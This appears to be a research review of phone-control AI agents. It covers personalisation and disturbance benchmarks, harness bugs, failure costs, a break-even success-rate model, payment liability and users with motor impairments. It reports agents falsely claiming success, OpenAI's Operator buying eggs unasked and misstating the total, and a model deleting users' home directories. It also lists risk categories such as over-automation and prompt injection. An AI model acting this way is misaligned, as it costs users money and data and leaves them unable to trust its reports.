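Six open models completed between 47.5% and 53.7% of the tasks, but only 17% to 26% of the 120 combinations of template and variant worked for all ten users. With an average success rate of about 50%, this share could range from 0.1%, if failures were spread evenly, to 50%, if they all fell on the same tasks. The actual figures are in between, so some tasks work reliably, but success on many others depends on whose phone it is.

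Some of that variation could be chance, since Park and colleagues report only one outcome per user and task. Their breakdown of tasks into subgoals is better evidence that personal content is responsible. The agents achieved 75% to 86% of the subgoals they reached on screens that look the same for everyone, compared with 65% to 71% on screens with personal content. All six models did worse on the personal screens, by 7 to 15 percentage points, and the gap widened to between 9 and 22 points when the target came from the user's own content. However, a shared screen often needs only a tap on a navigation button, while a personal one usually requires choosing from a list, which is harder whatever the list contains.

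Personal content misleads agents because the items around the target resemble it. For example, someone who likes gardening has a feed full of gardening posts. In one run, the agent had the exact title of a Reddit post but opened a similarly titled one that appeared first instead of scrolling on. In another, the right video was already on the screen, but the agent chose a different one from the same list. Wrong picks were more common before the target came into view. Some tasks involve replying "Understood" in a particular chat, where a wrong pick would send the message to the wrong person.

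PAIR may exaggerate the problem because it selects the items closest to a user's interests, and real histories are probably messier. But Park and colleagues also tested the models on recordings of 83 real phone users, and success was about five points lower on stretches of screen that contained text unique to one user. The tasks on those stretches also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

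#### What the RePAIR training changed

Park and colleagues then tried to train the problem away in one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. They started with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate correct demonstrations. Then they applied their own method, RePAIR, a form of reinforcement learning that compares users. The model attempts the same kind of task twice on each of two users' phones. For each subgoal k on a personal screen, run j gets a reward r_jk of 1 if it achieved the subgoal and 0 if it didn't. The run's overall score is

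A_j = (1/K) Σ_k (r_jk − μ_k)/σ_k

where K is the number of such subgoals, and μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards for subgoal k. Subgoals on which all four runs did equally well add nothing.

Suppose there are two subgoals. Both runs on the first user's phone achieve the first subgoal and both runs on the second user's phone miss it, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which become 1, 1, −1 and −1. All four runs achieve the second subgoal, so it contributes zero. Averaging over the two subgoals gives 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and training makes the actions in the first two runs more likely and those in the other two less likely. The model learns only from subgoals on which the runs differ.

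| | Tasks completed | Tasks that worked for all ten users | Subgoals achieved on personal screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 22.5% | 67.6% |
| After demonstrations | 55.1% | 20.0% | 71.9% |
| After RePAIR | 64.5% | 27.5% | 77.7% |

Imitating demonstrations raised the average success rate by almost eight points, but the share of tasks that worked for every user fell slightly, a drop developers would miss if they tracked only the average. RePAIR then improved both measures, and the variety of users seems to have contributed. With the same number of training rounds, training with eight users produced a success rate 8.6 points higher than training with one.

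The gains are probably somewhat overstated because, although the ten test users weren't in the training data, the researchers chose training tasks that had mixed results among those same ten users. Even after RePAIR, nearly three quarters of the tasks failed for at least one user.

All six models are small, with at most 30 billion parameters. A frontier model would probably do much better on PAIR overall, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed about four to six times as many tasks as UI-TARS-1.5-7B on GraceBench. Nobody has shown whether the gap between shared and personal screens would also shrink.

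### Pop-ups, delays and changed layouts

Liu, Da and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidReality*, took the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and added the nuisances of ordinary phone use. They created 24 types of disturbance in three groups:

- Changed screens, such as larger or smaller text, a dark theme, landscape orientation, a different display density or a half-loaded page.
- Interruptions, such as permission requests, advertisements, consent forms, rating prompts, notifications and update notices.
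- Faulty actions, such as taps that arrive late or not at all, frozen screens, apps that hang and sudden returns to the home screen.

The study gave each task one fixed disturbance, the same for all eight open models. The six GUI-Owl models lost between 13 and 25 percentage points. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B, the best of the six under normal conditions, fell from 67.7% to 43.1%, below the much smaller GUI-Owl-7B at 48.3%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had the largest reported drop, 36 points, but that figure deserves less weight because the model's undisturbed score comes from its developers' paper rather than from a run in the same setup.

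Faulty actions did the least damage to most models, since an agent that sees no change on the screen tends to try again. Losses from interruptions varied the most, from 2 points to 30. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 26 points to interruptions and 14 to changed screens, although Liu and colleagues describe changed screens as the most damaging group.

Only three types of disturbance lowered the score of every GUI-Owl model.

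| Disturbance | Average success without it | Average success with it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message notification | 73.3% | 13.3% | 60.0 |
| Compact display | 59.4% | 12.5% | 46.9 |
| Frozen screen | 69.4% | 47.2% | 22.2 |

The exact size of each type's effect is unreliable. The 24 types are spread over 116 tasks, so each type affects about five tasks on average, and the researchers ran each task once. Chance must play a considerable part, and one model did better in dark mode than in light mode. The overall drops are more reliable because they use all 116 tasks.

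Liu and colleagues also reviewed the failed runs by hand and found four recurring mistakes. When the layout changed, agents tapped where a button used to be, saw that nothing had happened, and tapped the same spot again, sometimes dozens of times. When an action silently failed, they often continued as though it had worked. One agent, creating a contact on a screen with small text, entered the phone number in the "Company" field and saved the contact without noticing the error.

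The other two mistakes followed interruptions. Some agents mistook a pop-up for part of the task. One agent, told to delete three recipes, met a fake security warning, pressed "Continue", and worked through several pages of security checks until it ran out of steps, without deleting any recipes. Others dismissed the interruption but then lost track of the task. One had opened the quick settings to turn the screen brightness up to maximum when a message arrived. It dismissed the message, ended up on the home screen and wrongly reported success. A user who couldn't see the screen well, or who had looked away, would have had no reason to doubt that report.

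Liu and colleagues added a check before every action. The same model looks at the latest screenshot and recent actions and checks whether it is repeating a failed action, whether the last action had its intended effect, whether something is covering the task, and whether it is still on the right track. If there's a problem, it gets a few steps to fix it before continuing. With this check, the number of tasks GUI-Owl-7B failed fell from 60 to 50 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. A difference of nine or ten tasks between single runs could be partly luck, and the extra model call at each step takes time. But it is plausible that the check also helps on an undisturbed phone, because agents repeat useless taps and miss their own typing errors there too.

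### Elements the agent can't reach and requests it misreads

AndroidWorld's apps are well suited to automatic checking, but many of them aren't the apps people use most. *Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced DailyDroid, a benchmark of 75 everyday tasks for 25 widely used apps, including Spotify, Instagram and Google Maps. The researchers ran each task twice with each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, once with only a text list of the screen's elements and once with a screenshot as well. Across the 300 runs, the success rate ranged from 27% to 33%, depending on the model and the input.

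About 40% of the runs failed for reasons that had little to do with the model's reasoning. Usually the software couldn't retrieve the app's screen elements, which alone ended nearly a third of all runs. Its list of elements omitted the title box in Calendar, the search bar in Google Books, the time selector in Clock and most of Reddit's page for writing a post. Screenshots didn't solve this. The model could sometimes see the right button, but the software could act only on listed elements, so the model explored other parts of the app until it ran out of steps.

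Missing labels and elements also hinder blind people who use screen readers, so making apps more accessible would help both them and the agents. An agent that taps screen coordinates avoids this problem, but changed layouts can mislead it, as they did the GUI-Owl models. ARTEMIS tries identifiers first and falls back on coordinates, which looks like a sensible compromise.

Misreadings were less common. The agents confused the fields for last name and phone number, and misunderstood directions about locations in Google Maps, so they searched for the wrong route. In tasks with several parts, such as calling somebody, hanging up and then sending a message, they often failed to press the final "send" button. Zhang and colleagues attributed failures in ten of GPT-4o's 75 text-only runs and seven of o4-mini's to wrong predictions. With screenshots, the numbers fell to seven and three. Switching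 to the newer o4-mini and adding screenshots therefore removed most of these errors, but failures to retrieve elements hardly changed.

The stronger model hit the ten-step limit in ten runs, compared with one for GPT-4o. It detected more of its mistakes and went back to correct them, which used up steps, while GPT-4o tended to continue without correcting its errors. A tight limit can therefore make a self-correcting agent look worse than it is, and GraceBench's 15-action limit may have a similar effect.

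OpenAI replaced both models long ago, so the 27% to 33% success rates are mostly of historical interest. The experiment also ran each task only once in each setting and used an old Android version because the software couldn't read most system apps on the newest one. The failures to reach screen elements are the finding most likely to hold up, at least for agents that depend on the same kind of list.

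### Faults in the software around the model

In DailyDroid, the software between the model and the phone caused more failures than the model did. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of software in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*. They collected around 2,000 bug reports from 40 open-source projects in which a language model operates a web browser, a desktop computer or a phone, and examined the 208 most promising. They checked the closed reports against the developers' fixes and tried to reproduce the open ones, running 62 tasks 20 times each. This confirmed 99 defects. Searching for the same mistakes in the other projects raised the total to 335 confirmed failures.

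In one reported example, a desktop agent was supposed to send a WhatsApp message. It typed the text correctly and clicked where the "send" button was, but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message never went out. The model had chosen the right action, and a more capable model would probably have chosen the same one.

The failures occurred at every stage of an agent's loop:

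- 26% came from observing the screen, for instance when the software passed on an outdated or incomplete picture of it.
- 31% came from planning, mostly because the software let the agent continue without checking whether it was making progress.
- 25% came from executing actions, often because the model's command didn't match the format that the tool expected.
- 18% came from feedback, as when a tool reported success before the screen had changed.

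In 119 of the 335 cases, or 36%, the software produced a wrong result without stopping or showing an error. These failures are the worst for both uses, because a person may believe a message has gone out, and a test may pass although the agent never pressed the button it was meant to test. The brightness run in AndroidReality looked the same from the outside, although in that case the model had lost track of the task. Someone who sees only the final report can't tell a software fault from a model error, and may not realise anything went wrong.

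Shao and colleagues found at least two types of defect in 90% of the projects, so the problems aren't limited to a few careless developers. But these figures don't measure how often a user would encounter the defects. The researchers started from bug reports, which overrepresent failures, and counted a defect again each time they reproduced it in another project. Only seven of the 40 projects were for phones. Five of those seven had mismatched command formats, three lacked proper progress checks, and none reported results at the wrong moment. With so few projects, the absence of that last fault is weak evidence that phone agents generally avoid it.

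The same study also introduced MALVAGUARD, a tool that looks for missing checks in an agent's source code before release, without running the agent. On 20 further applications, it caught 76.8% of the defects, and 57.3% of its warnings were correct. That is accurate enough to be useful to a developer who can dismiss the false warnings, but the tool can't detect when a model picks the wrong chat.

### Gemini on a Pixel 10

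Independent tests of the consumer products are scarce. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, a late-November test for the technology site Android Authority, Singh (2026) tried Google's screen automation after an update brought it to the Pixel 10 in India, Japan and the UK. Gemini asked for permission once per app. It then checked Uber rides to the airport, listed the prices and confirmed they weren't unusually high. It also added groceries to a basket in Blinkit and repeated an old coffee order in Zomato, both with what Singh calls "a bit of back-and-forth". It left the final review and payment to the user.

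All three errands ended satisfactorily, and using an ordinary phone and live apps made the test more realistic than any of the benchmarks. But three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that succeeded only half the time would still complete three errands in a row one time in eight. Google had also chosen which apps to support, and Singh could easily answer Gemini's questions by touch. For someone who selects every item with a switch, answering them might have taken longer than the errand.

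## What a failure costs and what success rate that cost requires

When Gemini repeated Singh's old coffee order, it left the payment to him. If it had put the wrong coffee in the basket, he could have removed it with a tap or two. Once he had paid, the same mistake would have left him requesting a refund or with a coffee he didn't want. How often an agent has to succeed depends on what its failures cost, and that cost has several parts.

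### Four properties of a failure

Failures differ in how severe they are, whether anyone can reverse them, how soon the user notices them, and how much effort they take to repair. Some common failures are hard to rank because they are worse than others in one of these ways but better in another.

| Failure | Severity | Reversibility | When the user notices | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the wrong contact | From mild embarrassment to a serious breach of privacy | Sometimes, for a short time | Often when the wrong person replies | Seconds to delete, longer to explain |
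| Silently changed setting | Usually small, but it can build up | Usually complete | Days or weeks later, if ever | Short, once the user knows which setting it was |
| Duplicate order | The price of the order | Easy before shipping, by return afterwards | At the bank's alert or on delivery | One tap, or a parcel to send back |
| Task reported as done that wasn't | Depends on what the user was relying on | Complete until a deadline passes | When something fails to happen | Doing the task, plus any consequences |

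A reversible failure can become irreversible if it is discovered late. *From Interaction to Impact*, a study from Apple and the University of Washington (Zhang, Schoop and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of messaging apps that let a sender retract a message for only about two minutes. Even retracting the message in time doesn't help if the recipient has already read it.

Reversibility alone is a poor measure of how serious a failure is. One participant in the Apple study had accidentally changed the difficulty level in a language-learning app. Changing it back would have taken seconds, but she didn't notice straight away, and the change affected her learning for a long time.

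Tapping again when the screen doesn't change helped agents with failed taps in AndroidReality, but it can also cause duplicate orders. If the first tap on "Order" went through and the confirmation page is just slow to load, a second tap may place the same order again.

When an agent falsely reports success, most of the harm comes from the user not correcting the failure. For example, a user who wrongly believes the agent set a medication reminder may miss a dose, when they would have set the reminder themselves if they had known the agent failed.

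### Two published classifications

*OS-Sentinel* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MobileRisk, a set of 204 recorded runs on Android, half safe and half unsafe. Each unsafe run belongs to one of ten categories.

| Category | Meaning | Share of unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Over-automation | Doing sensitive tasks without the user's awareness or approval | 18.6% |
| Privacy violations | Disclosing or mishandling sensitive data | 17.6% |
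| Compliance violations | Breaking laws or an organisation's rules | 14.7% |
| Destructive operations | Irreversible actions such as deleting files | 12.7% |
| Malicious use | Carrying out a harmful request | 9.8% |
| Harmful content | Producing or spreading offensive material | 5.9% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the input | 5.9% |
| Resource abuse | Wasting battery or computing power, for instance by endless tapping | 5.9% |
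| UI manipulation | Misleading the user, or falling for misleading screen elements such as advertisements | 4.9% |
| Security evasion | Getting around built-in protections | 3.9% |

Malicious use, harmful content and prompt injection start with the user's input, and the other seven categories come from the agent itself. The shares depend on which runs the researchers chose to collect, so they don't show how often agents fail in each way.

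The Apple study classifies actions by their consequences. Twelve experts in AI and interface design refined a list of 10 general and 35 specific categories in workshops. The general categories include the effects on the user and on other people, reversibility, what remains after an action is reversed, whether repeating the action changes anything, and whether the user can verify that the action worked. Fifteen participants then recorded actions they wouldn't want an agent to perform unsupervised, such as changing account details.

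The two schemes classify several of the hard cases differently. In MobileRisk, a purchase is over-automation if it was unapproved and safe if it was approved, while the Apple scheme treats both as monetary transactions with the same consequences. A harmless text to the wrong person doesn't clearly fit MobileRisk unless it reveals private information, but the Apple scheme covers its effect on the recipient and on the sender's reputation. Only the Apple scheme has a category for actions that have a different effect when repeated, which suits the duplicate order.

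The two studies differ most on false reports of success. Under MobileRisk's instructions, annotators label a run a "safe failure" if the agent doesn't finish the task but causes no side effects, data leak or damage. An agent that does nothing but reports that it set a medication reminder would therefore count as safe. The Apple scheme includes a category for whether a user can verify an action. Its example is someone who tries to turn off a garden watering system by phone and, if the command fails, may not find out until the water bill arrives. But Zhang and colleagues left this category out of their tests of language models because nearly all their recorded actions could be verified on the screen. Neither study therefore shows how much harm false reports cause.

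Reversibility was hard to judge in the Apple study. The first two annotators of each recording agreed on it only 55.5% of the time, although they agreed on the overall level of impact 95.0% of the time. The three levels were fine to automate, needs confirmation, and "I'd rather do this myself". People seem to know whether they would let an agent do something even when they disagree about whether it can be undone.

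The best model in the study was a version of GPT-4 that received screenshots, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. It matched the human rating of impact in 58.4% of cases, compared with 49.3% for always answering "needs confirmation". Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the exact score is out of date, but a better model can't resolve disagreement among the annotators.

### The break-even success rate

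Neither classification puts a number on repair. To decide whether an agent is worth using, a person needs to compare the costs in a single unit, and time is the easiest. Let

- m be the time it takes to do the task by hand,
- s the time it takes to instruct the agent and check its work,
- r the average time it takes to repair a failure,
- p the agent's success rate,
- q the probability of an irreversible loss in a run, and L the average size of that loss, converted into time.

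The user spends s on every run and r on the share of runs that fail, 1 − p. On top of that comes an expected irreversible loss of qL. Delegating the task saves time on average if

s + (1 − p)r + qL < m

Moving s and qL to the right-hand side gives (1 − p)r < m − s − qL, and therefore

p > 1 − (m − s − qL)/r

Suppose a user without an impairment can do a task by hand in 40 seconds, while instructing and checking the agent takes 15. A failure adds 20 seconds to clean up and 40 to do the task by hand, or 60 in total. If failures cause no irreversible loss, the agent must succeed in more than 58% of runs (1 − 25/60) to save time on average. These figures and the variations below are illustrative.

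| Situation | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| Original example | 58% |
| Failures leave nothing to clean up (r = 40 s) | 38% |
| Repair takes five minutes (r = 300 s) | 92% |
| Instructing and checking takes longer (s = 35 s) | 92% |
| The user checks less and finds mistakes later (s = 8 s, r = 120 s) | 73% |
| Instructing and checking takes as long as the task (s = 40 s) | None |

If the user always does failed tasks by hand, r is at least m, and the break-even success rate can't fall below s/m, which is 38% in this example. An agent that is quick to instruct and check can therefore be useful even if it fails more often than it succeeds, provided its failures are harmless and obvious.

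The variables also affect one another. A user who skips the final check lowers s but discovers mistakes later, which raises r. In the table, cutting seven seconds of checking raises the break-even rate from 58% to 73%.

Only the user's time counts here. Minitap's early system took several minutes per task, which matters little if the user can do something else in the meantime. If they have to watch the whole run, s is far longer than 40 seconds and the task isn't worth delegating at any success rate. For somebody who uses switch access, m and r are both much larger, so the threshold can move either way. In app testing, the main harm comes from wrong test results.

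Breaking even is a low standard. At a 58% success rate, the user gains nothing on average and has to deal with a failure in about four runs in ten. The agent in the original example saves 19 seconds per task at 90% and nearly 24 at 98%. As long as qL is zero, an agent therefore provides most of the benefit well before it is close to perfect.

### Why rare losses need their own limit

Suppose the same agent irretrievably sends $200 to the wrong person in one run out of 1,000, and the user values their time at $20 an hour. The loss is then worth ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, so qL is 36 seconds per run. Raising the success rate from 90% to 100% would save only six more seconds per run. Even then the agent would save 25 seconds before counting the loss, so if q stays the same, no improvement in p can make it worth using.

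One might object that q wouldn't stay the same, because an agent that fails less often has fewer chances to lose money. That is partly right. If irreversible losses happen only in failed runs, and a fixed share h of failures causes one, then q = (1 − p)h and the rule becomes

p > 1 − (m − s)/(r + hL)

With h at 1%, the agent needs to succeed in more than 94% of runs, which is attainable. But h probably isn't fixed. As agents get better at recovering from wrong steps, wrong payments may make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Successful runs can also cause losses, for instance when an agent books the right flight but accepts an insurance policy the user didn't ask for.

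Committing actions therefore need a separate limit, which follows from the same inequality:

q < (m − s − (1 − p)r)/L

At a success rate of 98%, the example allows one $200 loss in about 1,500 runs. A user who delegates ten tasks a day would lose $200 between two and three times a year, in exchange for about 24 hours of saved time. The losses and the saved time are equal in value by construction, but few people would accept the trade. Some losses, such as a leaked diagnosis, also can't sensibly be converted into seconds. The formula is therefore best treated as giving an upper limit on q, and the acceptable rate is well below that limit.

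Safety-critical industries already set separate limits for catastrophic failures. Rabanser and colleagues note that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, a target that airlines cannot meet by reducing minor faults.

A recent case on desktop computers shows that a capable model can have a small q and a large L. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI's model irreversibly deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when it ran with full access and no sandbox. It mishandled a variable that points to the user's home directory and deleted the whole directory. OpenAI called this extremely rare, which is probably true, but that doesn't reduce the loss to the users affected.

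### The eggs that Operator bought

The best-documented unapproved purchase by an AI agent cost $31.43. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler tested OpenAI's Operator, which worked in its own web browser rather than on a phone, for The Washington Post article *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life*. He asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, gave it his address, and logged in to grocery delivery services so it could search them. He didn't think about the credit cards he had saved there.

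Operator found eggs for $5.99 at one shop, but the shop had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved on to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had ordered a dozen eggs for $13.19, plus $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees.

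The loss was small, and Fowler noticed it quickly only because his card company sent an alert. Operator reported the wrong amount. Besides choosing the eggs poorly, it bought them when he had only asked it to search.

OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required confirmation before any purchase. The company was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations" and had begun tightening the requirements.

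The company already had evidence that such failures would happen. Before the release, as OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes, it ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled expected use, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

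- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of email labels removed in bulk
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food order.

That gives a q of roughly 5%, although with only 100 prompts the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk by around 90%. If that applies equally to the five worst errors, about one run in 200 would still have caused such an error. Most of these errors did much less harm than losing $200, so they don't breach the limit in the example, but a misdated medication reminder might be worse.

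In the same document, OpenAI reported that Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it, on a test set of 607 tasks. After replacing the model behind Operator in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported 94%, including every financial transaction in the set. This is an improvement where it matters most, but it doesn't prove that the agent will always ask before spending money. The remaining 6% also includes actions that OpenAI considered risky enough to require confirmation.

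### Who pays for the loss

Fowler had given Operator access to his accounts. The American law that limits a consumer's losses from debit cards and bank transfers covers only unauthorised transfers. Its definition of these, quoted in the National Law Review, excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave a card, code or other means of access. According to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the user is therefore responsible even if the agent goes beyond what they wanted, unless the user had told the bank that they had withdrawn the agent's access or the bank broke its own security procedures.

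Credit cards give the user a little more protection. A payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that exceeds its instructions. But the cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the shop usually bears the loss, even though it only filled an order.

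Goodwin considers the position between user and bank largely settled. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) is more cautious, noting that regulators haven't yet applied these definitions to AI agents. Chargeflow sells dispute services to shops, so it has an interest in making the risk look large, but its caution seems justified until a court or regulator decides such a case. According to another Chargeflow guide, as of November 2026 no law in force in the US, the EU or the UK was written for purchases by agents.

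Card companies have started to settle who pays for an agent's mistakes, and Visa and American Express have taken opposite approaches. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. American Express has promised to protect eligible cardholders from charges caused by a registered agent's mistake. In 2026, Mastercard still presented whether the shop, the agent's developer or the user should pay as an open question.

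The companies that make the agents accept little of the risk. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a payment feature, in November 2026. Under its terms, as Chargeflow summarises them, OpenAI doesn't decide on or fund refunds unless the law requires it. The user approves the displayed shop, items, amount and delivery details for each purchase with a check such as Face ID. This step would have prevented the egg purchase, but it also gives a user who approves the wrong item in a hurry a weaker case for a refund.

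The least settled question is whether users can recover money from an agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. In its example, an agent books a flight that meets all the user's stated criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

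Phone-control agents may fall outside much of the new system. The Visa and American Express programmes cover registered agents, which identify themselves and, in Visa's case, pay with special card credentials. An agent that taps "Buy" in a shopping app typically uses the card already saved there, so the shop and the bank would probably see an ordinary order from the customer's own phone. The device data at least point to the company if the agent runs on a company's servers, but if it runs on the user's phone, they point to the user, who may struggle to show that an agent made the purchase unless it kept a log.

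For the break-even rule, L should include only the part of a loss that the user bears. A guarantee like American Express's lets the user file a claim for an otherwise irreversible loss, which lowers L and adds some time to r. No payment rule covers a message sent to the wrong person or a deleted photo. Any compensation for those would depend on the provider's terms and general law, and might not repair much of the harm.

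## What users with motor impairments need from an agent

Singh could have removed a wrong coffee from his basket with a tap or two. For someone who controls a phone with one switch, each tap can take ten seconds or more, whether they are correcting an agent's mistake or ordering the coffee themselves. Slow access increases both the time lost when an agent fails and the time saved when it succeeds, so it isn't obvious whether these users need a more reliable agent than other people do.

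### How fast and accurate the existing access methods are

Most measurements come from typing on computers rather than using phones. Koester and Arthanat pooled 39 studies in *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments*. The last column of the table applies their averages to the 26 characters of "Book a ride to the airport", counting five characters as a word.

| Method | People | Average words a minute | Range | Time to enter the request |
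|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 50 | 15.4 | 3.5–32.2 | 20 s |
| Physical keyboard | 164 | 12.5 | 1.2–48 | 25 s |
| On-screen keyboard with a pointer | 52 | 4.2 | 0.6–11.8 | 74 s |
| On-screen keyboard with switch scanning | 34 | 1.7 | 0.5–6.5 | 187 s |

Speeds vary widely among users of each method, and the fastest switch user typed faster than the average pointer user. The speech studies date from 2001 to 2015, so current software would probably do better, at least with typical speech. *MotorEase* (2024), a paper on a tool that finds accessibility problems in mobile apps, cites averages of 3 words a minute for switch users and close to 40 for people who type by touch.

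Selecting items is slow too. *A Usability Study of Nomon* (Bonaker, Nel and colleagues, 2023) compared a new switch interface with ordinary row-column scanning among seven people with motor impairments. In row-column scanning, one click picks a row and a second picks an item in that row. One woman with cerebral palsy, choosing among 60 pictures, waited six seconds on average between clicks when scanning, or about 12 seconds per selection. At the other extreme, a man with muscular dystrophy normally used a scanning speed of a tenth of a second.

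Four of the six people who did the picture task had average error rates of 2.3% or less. The other two averaged 10% and 14% with row-column scanning, although two very poor attempts account for most of the 14%. These rates include only errors that remained after correction. Bonaker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 15% of scans contained a timing error, even with settings optimised for each person.

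Fatigue makes this worse. The charities that helped recruit the participants recommended testing for no more than ten minutes at a time. One participant can get acid reflux when she concentrates on clicking precisely, and over long periods this leads to more wrong clicks. The charities also warned that some people would have to wait for a carer to open the website and check the switch before starting.

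Speech is the fastest method on average, but it works poorly for some of the people who need it most. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,070 disabled AI users for the American Foundation for the Blind, found that people with speech disabilities were among those who had particular trouble with voice assistants misunderstanding them. One person who stutters said the assistant treats a long pause as the end of the command. In *Development of a Sensing Platform Based on Hands-Free Interfaces*, two volunteers driving a wheelchair scored 93% and 87% on a skills test with head control, but 63% and 67% with voice control.

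Small targets on phone screens are still difficult to select accurately with gaze control, according to *Multi-stage gaze-controlled virtual keyboard using eye tracking*. *Performance Analysis of a Head and Eye Motion-Based Control Interface*, a study of controls for an assistive robot, found more errors with an eye tracker than with head movements in a pointing task, both for ten people without impairments and for one with tetraplegia. The woman with cerebral palsy in the Nomon study normally uses gaze control, but she often switches to scanning outdoors because sunlight interferes with the tracker.

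Many people with tremor or weak hands use none of these methods and tap the screen with difficulty. Bowman, Robinson and colleagues (2023) point out in *I just thought it was me* that accessibility research pays less attention to them than to people with severe impairments. In a thesis on smartphone use, Naftali notes that small targets and multi-finger gestures are typical obstacles. Naftali also warns that most touchscreen studies of people with motor impairments took place in laboratories, which leaves out much of what affects phone use in daily life.

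### The break-even rate for a switch user

We can use these speeds to estimate how long an errand takes by switch. If booking a taxi requires 18 selections at 12 seconds each, and typing a 25-character address takes three minutes at the average scanning speed, the total is almost 400 seconds. Suppose the user can speak the request, and instructing and checking the agent takes 30 seconds. If repairing a failure takes ten minutes, including doing the task by hand, the break-even rule from the previous section gives 1 − (400 − 30)/600, or 38%. The table varies this example, still assuming no irreversible losses.

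| Situation | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| Spoken request, ten-minute repair | 38% |
| Nothing to clean up, so the user just does the task by hand (r = 400 s) | 8% |
| The user enters the request by switch (s = 200 s) | 67% |
| One failure in ten has to wait two hours for a carer (r = 1,260 s on average) | 71% |
| Every failure has to wait two hours for a carer (r = 7,200 s) | 95% |
| Only a carer could do the task without the agent (m = 7,200 s, r = 7,800 s) | 8% |

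The threshold for the user without an impairment in the previous section was 58%. Repair takes one and a half times as long as the task in both examples, so being slower at both lowers the threshold, because giving the instruction takes much less time relative to the task and the repair. The threshold rises when repair takes longer relative to the task, for instance when an agent leaves the phone on a screen that the user can't get out of.

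The 95% figure counts every minute of waiting as lost. That is about right if the user also relies on the phone to write, call people and control the lights, but too strict if they can do something else in the meantime. Even when only one failure in ten requires a carer, the threshold is 71%, so preventing the failures that require a carer may help a user more than raising the average success rate.

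A user who can't speak and types a request letter by letter has already spent half the time the errand would have taken without the agent. A list of saved requests, such as "taxi to the hospital", would replace the typing with one or two selections.

Measuring the benefit in time also understates it for people who tire quickly. The taxi booking takes 43 selections, counting each letter as one, or 86 presses of the switch. Approving an agent's booking might take two presses. The same rule works with presses instead of seconds.

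### Whether slow repair justifies a stricter standard

It seems natural to demand more of an agent for someone who can't easily correct its mistakes. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People with motor impairments take longer to stop an agent and to repair what it did.
2. Each failure therefore costs them more.
3. The more a failure costs, the more reliable an agent has to be.
4. So an agent for these users has to be more reliable than one for other people.

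Users with motor impairments may need more time to stop an agent. In Koester and Simpson's *Performance On The Scanning Wizard ‘Switch’ Test*, 17 switch users took an average of 1.29 seconds to press and release a switch after a visual prompt, compared with 0.48 seconds for people without impairments. That difference is small, but reaching a stop button by scanning could take 12 seconds. An agent that acts every two to four seconds, like Anthropic's Android connector, would take three to six more actions in that time. The phone may also be out of view. *Not Just Pockets* (2026), a study of how wheelchair users carry their phones, cites earlier observations that some people keep the phone on their lap or in a bag on the wheelchair when they aren't using it. However, a user with clear speech might stop an agent as quickly as anyone else, and a switch reserved for stopping would remove most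 of the delay for others.

The second premise holds for failures that the user has to repair. It is less clear that it holds for irreversible failures, since $200 sent to the wrong person is lost however the user operates the phone. Slow access mainly makes such losses more likely, because the user has less chance of stopping the agent in time.

The argument's third premise is wrong, at least as a general claim. Worse failures call for a higher success rate only if the benefit of a success stays the same, and for switch users that benefit is also greater. An agent that fails most of the time could still be worth trying for an errand that otherwise has to wait for a carer, as long as its failures are harmless.

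Committing actions still need a strict standard, but the break-even rule from the previous section can't justify one. Suppose the agent succeeds in 90% of the switch user's runs, with the ten-minute repair. It then saves 310 seconds per run, so under the rule the user could accept one $200 loss in about 116 runs. A user without an impairment could accept only one in about 1,900 at the same success rate. At ten tasks a day, the switch user would break even while losing $200 every twelve days, which few people would tolerate. The rule allows more harm to people who need the agent more. The limit on harmful committing actions should therefore be at least as strict for disabled users as for everybody else, however much time the agent saves them.

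For ten ordinary errands a day, the 90% agent saves this user about 52 minutes daily. Raising its success rate to 99% would save another nine minutes. If a developer withholds the agent until it reaches 99%, the user goes without the 52 minutes a day in the meantime.

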